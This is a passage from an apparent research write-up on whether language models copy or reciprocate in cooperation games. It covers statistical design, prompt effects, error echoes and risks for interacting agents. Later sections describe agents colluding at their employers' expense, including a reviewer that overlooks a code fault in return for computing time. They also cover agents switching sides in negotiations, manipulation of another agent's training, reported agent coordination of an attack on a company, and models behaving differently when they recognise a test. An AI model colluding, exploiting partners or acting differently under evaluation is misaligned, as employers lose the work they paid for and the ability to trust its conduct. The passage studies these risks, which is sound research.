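Suppose b₁ to b₅ are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0. They add up to 2.5, which is the model's full response when B chose the move, the labels are ordinary and the reply goes to B. Copying the letter accounts for 24% of this response, imitating the action or effect for 12%, outcome-based reciprocity for 20%, upstream reciprocity for 4% and intention-based reciprocity for 40%.

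If this model otherwise gives half the time, it will give 78% of the time after help and 22% after no help. Reversing the labels narrows the gap, with rates of 66% and 34%. Calling the model either a copier or a reciprocator would be misleading, so researchers should report all the coefficients with their margins of error. If any coefficient is negative, they should leave out the percentages.

*Nicer Than Humans* also scores behaviour as a mixture, but of whole strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. It separately counts how often a model copied its opponent's last move, but only with ordinary labels.

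If a model always gives in one condition and never in another, the regression's best-fitting coefficient is infinite. To correct a related measure, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose adding 0.5 to the number of cooperative answers and 1 to the total, then capping the result. 50 gifts in 50 answers then become 50.5 in 51, and the log odds are 4.6 instead of infinite.

### How many answers are enough?

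Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two conditions, with rates near 50%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent answers they need in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2² = 98

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

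Testing interactions takes many more answers. Checking whether a response is 20 points larger after chosen moves than after forced ones requires comparing four averages, each based on 196 answers. The coefficient b₅ compares eight averages, so detecting a 20-point difference takes 392 answers for each, or 3,136 in total.

Testing several coefficients increases the chance of a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends naming a few main comparisons in advance and correcting for their number. With five comparisons and a 1% threshold for each, the basic figure rises from 98 to 146.

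### Why repeated answers count for less

These calculations assume independent answers, but fifty answers to one prompt mainly show how the model responds to that wording. If the wording encourages giving, it affects all fifty. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers may be independent draws from a model's responses to one prompt, but they are not like answers from different people. At a temperature of 0, they are nearly the same answer repeated.

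*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Gemini models, shows how much this can matter. It collected 8,830 answers, but to only 350 prompts. The intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the answers to the same prompt are, was 0.171. The loss of information depends on this correlation and the number of answers per prompt:

design effect = 1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × intraclass correlation

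With about 25 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.15, so the 8,830 answers were worth about 1,716 independent ones.

If the same correlation applied to the donation game, ten answers per prompt would give a design effect of 2.54. Researchers would then need 249 answers, spread across 25 prompts, in each condition instead of 98 independent answers. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, they would need at least 17 prompts per condition (98 × 0.171, rounded up). The correlation could be quite different in this game, so they should estimate it in a pilot.

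It helps to use every wording in every condition, because a wording that generally encourages giving then affects both sides of each comparison. The regression should include one term for each wording's general effect and another for its effect on how the model responds to being helped. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses a similar method to separate the effects of prompts, models and random sampling. A simpler option is to average the answers to each prompt before comparing prompts, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does.

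Seventeen near-identical paraphrases would provide less evidence than seventeen distinct prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that benchmarks overstate their sample sizes when they count related prompts as independent.

### Checking that the model understands the game

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello asked models about the payoffs, the permitted actions, what each player had done in a given round, and the running totals. The models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy. Llama 2 struggled with totals until the researchers added them to the prompt, after which its answers were nearly perfect.

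For the eight-condition design, researchers should also ask the model, in separate requests, what each letter does for each player, whether B chose its move, who will receive the reply and whether another round follows.

Good answers didn't always carry over to play. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 began to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt contained only the latest ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50.

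### Testing the analysis on simulated agents

Before using the regression on a language model, researchers should check that it can recover known rules. They can write a short program for each row of the prediction table, have it answer the same prompts and add mistakes to 5% of its answers. The token copier should produce a b₁ of about 5.9 (2 × ln 19), with b₂ to b₆ near 0. The imitator of effects should produce the same value for b₂, the outcome-based reciprocator for b₃, the intention-based reciprocator for b₅ and the repeater for b₆. The strategic payoff maximiser should have a low b₀ and no large response to B's move. Programs that mix several rules in known proportions would test the mixture score.

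Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, similarly trained classifiers on simulated games played by four known strategies, with either no mistakes or a 5% mistake rate, and then applied the best classifier to language models. But the simulated games had a single category for tit-for-tat, which would include both copiers and reciprocators, so the classifier could not learn to tell them apart.

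One simulated agent should return empty answers, to check whether the software records them as defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that, because of this error, 78% of the prisoner's dilemma moves recorded for the model Kimi K2 were defections that the model never chose. Across all their models, recorded cooperation fell to 76%, but it stayed at 89% or higher among valid answers.

### Changing the wording and the reasoning

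Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game in three ways to see how much wording mattered. GPT-4o Mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original description and 65% to 67% with the other two, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to 59% with all three. Lin recommends combining each version of the feature under study with several irrelevant changes in wording, so that researchers can estimate the effect of the feature separately from the effect of the wording.

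*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models in several games. Swapping the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Such changes in presentation had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as a new persona or moral language, had one in 56 of 111.

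Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. Researchers should therefore run the full design with and without written reasoning and report the results separately. A model could copy letters when it answers immediately but reciprocate when it reasons first, and averaging the results would hide the difference.

Bin Tareaf also gives an example of a misleading cue in the experiment itself. Groups of 24 agents had to settle on one of ten names, and six models agreed as early as his method could detect. Because every agent had seen the names in the same order, this looked like agreement without negotiation. When each agent got its own order, most of the models still settled on the same name but took longer. He added this control only after reading the transcripts.

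### Models that recognise the game or the test

A model may recall how people are supposed to play a famous game instead of responding to its partner. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that Qwen3.5-9B answered perfectly on named textbook games but did poorly on unnamed payoff tables with random numbers. It came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of games with two options per player and 2% of games with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Choosing the option with the best worst case succeeded in 72% of the two-option games, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's poor results. Adding three solved examples reduced its success from 34% to 10%.

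Payne and Alloui-Cros take the opposite view, based on their prisoner's dilemma tournaments. They argue that models can't have memorised how to play against unfamiliar, partly random opponents, and that different models have distinct styles. These points are good evidence that the models weren't replaying whole games from memory, but a model could still apply a remembered rule, such as tit-for-tat, to an opponent it had never played.

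Leaving out the name of the game, as Gao and Raffo did, is sensible, but a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. A stronger control is to change the payoffs so that the well-known answer no longer earns the most points. Bin Tareaf did this with an ultimatum game in which the responder got 40 points for rejecting an offer. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting any offer below 40 would have earned it more. Its limit was about a third of the total, which is where people often set theirs in the ordinary game.

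He also changed a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defection in the last round can therefore come from a remembered habit rather than from the end of strategic cooperation. Researchers should include a version of the last-round test in which defecting gains nothing.

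Asking models whether they recognised a game was much less useful, because their answers didn't predict how they played.

A model could also behave differently because it recognises that it is in an experiment. None of the studies cited in this section tested whether this affects reciprocity. Lin notes that models infer a whole situation from small cues, so two letters and a payoff table might be enough for a model to recognise an experiment. To test this, researchers could put the same choice into an ordinary work task, such as two scheduling agents deciding whether to give up a meeting slot. If the coefficients for reciprocity shrank while comprehension stayed the same, the original result might depend on the model recognising an experiment. The work setting could also have caused the change, so researchers should add a third version that keeps the work task but states that it is a test.

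## What would mirroring mean for the safety of agents that deal with one another?

AI agents that buy, sell or share work on people's behalf will sometimes make mistakes. If two agents each repeat the other's last move, a single mistake can disrupt their cooperation for a long time.

### How one mistake echoes

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma, and A defects by mistake in round 2:

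| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D | D |
| B | C | C | D | C | D | D (mistake) | D |

In round 3, B copies A's mistaken defection. A copies B's defection in round 4, and they take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. B's mistake in round 6 leaves both of them defecting. If A had mistakenly cooperated in that round instead, they would have returned to mutual cooperation.

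Over a long game, two such players cooperate only half the time. Let e be the probability of a mistake and xₜ the probability that a player cooperates in round t. A player cooperates by correctly copying a cooperation or by failing to copy a defection:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₜ + e(1 − xₜ)

If both players intend to cooperate in the first round, this gives:

xₜ = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ᵗ

For any small e above 0, the last term shrinks towards 0, so cooperation falls to one half. Rarer mistakes only slow the fall. If 1% of moves are mistakes, each player cooperates 91% of the time in round 10 but only 57% in round 100, so a ten-round test would hardly reveal the problem. All four outcomes eventually become equally common, and with the standard payoffs each player averages 2.25 points per round instead of 3. Murase and Baek (2020) point out in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*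 that two players who chose at random would earn the same.

The pattern is different when agents take turns, as they usually do when they exchange messages. If A defects by mistake, B copies the defection, A then copies B, and every move is a defection until the next mistake. With mistakes in 1% of moves, these runs last 100 moves on average. The agents still cooperate half the time overall, but they alternate between long stretches of cooperation and defection.

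### How forgiveness repairs a mistake

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. If f is the total probability that it does so, deliberately or by mistake, and e is the probability of a mistake on any move, two such players each cooperate in a fraction f/(f + e) of rounds in the long run. A copier cooperates after a defection only by mistake, so f equals e and two copiers each cooperate in half of rounds. If 1% of moves are mistakes, deliberately overlooking one defection in ten raises cooperation to about 92%.

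Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a partner who always defects gains 3 points each time a generous player overlooks a defection, while a partner who always cooperates earns 2 points per round. Constant defection therefore earns more than cooperation if the generous player overlooks more than two thirds of defections. Forgiveness should also be unpredictable. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row lets the partner safely defect every other round. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving at random, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains.

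Another approach is for the player who made the mistake to accept the punishment. In the example above, a contrite A would cooperate in round 3 while B retaliated, and again in round 4 instead of copying B's defection. B would copy A's cooperation from round 3, so both would cooperate in round 4. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity works very well with partners who have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition works even better with partners who have.

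Murase and Baek describe a rule that uses both players' moves from the last two rounds. After defecting by mistake, a player following the rule defects once more, then cooperates while its partner punishes it, and mutual cooperation resumes in the next round. When mistakes are rare, the rule also ensures that the player never earns less than its partner in the long run. Tit-for-tat offers the same protection, but it can't repair mistakes this way because it copies the partner's last move regardless of whether that move was a response to its own defection.

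An outcome-based reciprocator that returns exactly what it last received makes the same moves as a copier in the ordinary game, so it produces the same echo. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger, so two players following them would almost never cooperate again after the first mistake. Claude Sonnet 4's answers matched the Forgiver strategy. After one mistake, two Forgivers take turns defecting, as two copiers do, but the next mistake by either player restores cooperation. If mistakes are rare, they spend half their time in mutual cooperation and half taking turns defecting, which gives a cooperation rate of 75%.

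*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players take turns and make mistakes, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy needs some randomness. After mutual defection, the player must cooperate with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

### A copier's score describes its partners

A last-move copier cooperates about as often as its partner does, whether that is 90% of the time or 10%. Its cooperation score therefore reflects the researchers' choice of partners. Testing it against a copy of itself doesn't solve this problem, because if neither copy makes mistakes, the score depends entirely on their opening moves.

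A copier and a model that always cooperates also have identical records when all their partners cooperate. A developer who tests only with such partners can't tell which model a defector could exploit indefinitely and which would defect in return. Researchers should therefore report how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects, along with how often the partners cooperated.

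Averages can also hide exploitation. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if their choices differ. Larger models tested by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos chose each side about half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but they did so by switching sides often. One player gained an advantage of up to 64 points over 50 rounds.

Testing each model separately may also fail to predict how different models will behave together. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. In mixed groups, some models treated the announcements as commitments and others as non-binding. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Copying earlier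 moves can't explain a gap in the first round, though some agents may have followed what others announced.

### Steering an agent that copies

An agent that recognizes that its partner copies its last move can choose the partner's next action by taking that action first. The limit described earlier on how far tit-for-tat can fall behind offers little protection here, because it applies to symmetric games, and agents in real work rarely have the same things at stake.

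Suppose two agents work for different companies, and in each round each can share a document or withhold it. One of them, the copier, repeats its counterpart's last move. When the counterpart shares, it loses nothing and the copier's company gains 1 point. When the copier shares, its company loses 4 points and the counterpart gains 6. If the counterpart shares every round, the copier does too, so the counterpart gains 6 points per round while the copier's company loses a net 3. A reciprocator that tries to return as much as it received would withhold its document, because giving 0 points is closer to the 1 it received than giving 6.

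Copying can cause harm even when the agents aren't exchanging anything. If one agent skips a safety check that doesn't matter for its task, an agent that copies it may skip a check that its own task needs.

Repeated labels might help a counterpart do this. As described earlier, Llama-3-8B favoured the move that filled its history when the labels were neutral, though possibly for reasons other than copying.

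### Steering an agent through its training

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied a slower form of influence, in which one agent affects what another learns. They trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, in 20-round games. An ordinary learner updated its weights after every game to increase its own score. A "shaper" updated only after five games, so its training rewarded moves that changed the other agent's later behaviour. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes.

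In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 points and the remaining learner 0.10. The shaper kept its partner cooperating for a while by cooperating some of the time, then gradually defected more. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past outcomes did not have the same effect.

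By the end, the learner was cooperating with a partner that nearly always defected. If it had been copying the partner's last move, it would have defected too. An agent that kept to tit-for-tat could not have been exploited in this way. The danger arises when developers keep training a model on its dealings with other agents, because one of those agents could then influence the training.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of training runs and averaged 1.30 points per round, while pairs with a shaper hunted stags and earned 3.96 each. The researchers also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation. It then led the other agent to cooperate, even though that agent still had the ordinary payoffs.

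### Does defection spread from one agent to another?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had every pair of their four models play ten games of 50 rounds. They measured how far play was from the equilibrium of mutual defection, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means both players cooperated in every round.

| Pairing in the prisoner's dilemma | Distance from mutual defection |
|---|---|
| Two different larger models | 2.00 |
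| Llama 3 8B and a larger model | 0.07 to 0.09 |

The larger models cooperated with one another in every round, but a distance of 0.09 means they cooperated with Llama 3 8B in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average. These results come from prompts that asked for a move without any reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, both effects were weaker and varied a lot between games.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the defection contagious and explain it as the larger model's best response to a defector. Defecting is the sensible reply to a partner that will keep defecting, but in a single round it is also the best reply to a partner that cooperates. A model that considered only the current round would therefore have defected against the other large models too. The larger models must have been responding to their partner's actual or expected conduct.

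Copying, retaliation and self-protection would all produce this result. Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by having the partner defect for ten rounds and then cooperate for the rest of the game. A last-move copier would start cooperating again one round after the partner did, while a grim trigger player would never cooperate again.

Each of these games had only two players, so they did not test whether a model would carry the defection to its next partner, as the word "contagious" also suggests. Testing this would require a third agent that had always cooperated. If the larger model defected against that agent after playing Llama 3 8B, the defection would have spread. A model that copied the latest move in its record could do this, whereas one that reciprocated towards each partner separately would cooperate.

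*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) is about imitation in larger groups. Herding, in which agents follow others in the group, is closer to conformity than to copying a partner's last move.

### Agents that take over their partner's role

In customer service, mirroring can do more damage than copying a move. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents act as customers and sellers in hotel bookings, car sales and supply-chain purchases. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

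The study covered more than 2,500 conversations. Another language model judged whether an agent had abandoned its role and taken on its partner's, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 91.1% of 150 checked conversations. Agents took on their partner's role in 5% to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model. Reasoning models did so 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

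Role switching also varied with the setting, as GPT-4o took over its partner's role in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply-chain purchases. Explicitly telling agents to represent only the customer's interests made some models switch less often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still switched in about two thirds of its conversations.

Requiring agents to state their role in a separate field with every message lowered the rate to 9%. But the researchers tested this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one of the worst affected. The drop from about a third to 9% therefore overstates the effect of the separate field.

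These results show agents losing their roles, but they don't show last-move copying. The change typically appeared after seven or eight turns, whereas a last-move copier would repeat its partner from the first reply. It wasn't reciprocity either, because the customer's agent had no favour to return. Customer agents changed roles more often than sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this could be because training data emphasizes the business side of such conversations. If so, some agents may have been returning to a familiar role instead of imitating their partner.

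Researchers could test this by pairing two customer agents, for example to arrange a shared hotel room. If one of them still began to sound like a hotel, it could not be copying its partner.

The cause may matter less than the result to the people the agents represent. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, so a company that counted only completed sales would not notice that its agent had changed sides.

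### When mirroring protects an agent

Predictable mirroring also has advantages. It deters exploitation because tit-for-tat limits how far a defector can get ahead. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that a partner that expects many more rounds does best by cooperating. People can also check a copier's behaviour easily, since they need only one line of the record to predict its next move.

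This deterrent works only if the partner expects to meet the copier again and the copier retaliates against the right agent. Suppose a copier deals with ten partners in random order and repeats the latest move in its record, whoever made it. On average, nine in ten of its replies to a defection then go to agents other than the defector. Those agents may have done nothing wrong, and the defector has little reason to stop.

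The deterrent would work only if the copier tracked each partner separately, for example by copying the last move recorded under the current partner's name.

### Is reciprocity safer?

A true reciprocator considers what an action does to others, but whether this makes it safer than an agent that copies depends on the kind of reciprocity and on who is harmed. The table compares three dispositions, assuming that the agent understands its situation and can recognize its partner.

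| Situation | Last-move copier | Outcome-based reciprocator | Intention-based reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner defects by accident | Defects | Defects | Cooperates if it knows about the accident |
| Partner shares a worthless document to get a valuable one | Shares | Withholds | Withholds, unless the gift appears costly |
| Two agents can do each other the same favour at their employers' expense | Keeps exchanging favours once they start | Keeps exchanging favours once they start | Keeps exchanging favours once they start |
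| Two agents can do each other different favours at their employers' expense | Can't repeat the partner's favour | Can exchange favours | Can exchange favours |

In the second row, the intention-based reciprocator withholds because the halfway formula excludes wasteful options. Withholding the document would have saved the counterpart nothing, so the formula excludes that option and gives sharing the document a kindness of 0. A counterpart could still get something in return by pretending that sharing was a sacrifice. An outcome-based reciprocator that answers any amount of help with help would also share its document.

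Agents with either kind of reciprocity can also hold grudges. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports that in tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini was more likely than the other models to punish a partner that had betrayed it. This helped it win the final contest between the models, but it did relatively worse in longer games, where its own defections could permanently lose it an opponent's trust. An agent that copies its partner's last move holds no grudges, since it cooperates again after a single act of cooperation.

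The last two rows show the most serious danger for the people who employ the agents. Suppose one agent reviews another's code, and the other decides how much computing time the reviewer gets. The reviewer overlooks a fault, and the other agent gives it extra computing time in return. If each favour takes 1 point from the agent that does it, gives the other agent 3 and takes 4 from their employers, each agent gains 2 points from the exchange and the employers lose 8. A test that counted only the agents' points would record this as successful cooperation.

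Suppose one agent reviews code and its partner grants computing time. A reviewer that only copies its partner's last move can't trade favours with it, because the reviewer has no computing time to grant. If both agents reviewed code, the copier could approve its partner's work after the partner approved the copier's. Reciprocators can return a favour with a different kind of favour, which makes them more useful partners in honest work but also gives them more ways to collude.

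Agents have already worked together against their developers' intentions. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a preliminary analysis by outsiders, describes agents that asked one another for answers and pooled their results on a public wiki. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Agents can cooperate towards a goal without copying one another or repaying favours, so neither report is evidence about which of those two dispositions is safer.

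Researchers could test directly whether a model returns favours at its employer's expense. They would tell the model that another agent had given it 3 points, and that if it gave 3 points back, its employer would lose 0, 2 or 10. In other prompts, the employer's possible losses would be the same, but the other agent would have given nothing. If the earlier favour raised the model's rate of giving by 40 percentage points when the employer lost nothing and by 5 when it lost 10, the model would be reciprocating less to protect its employer's interests. If the increase stayed at 40 percentage points, the model would be either returning the favour regardless of the harm or copying the other agent's move. Reversing the option labels could show whether it was copying the letter. This test, too, has not yet been run.
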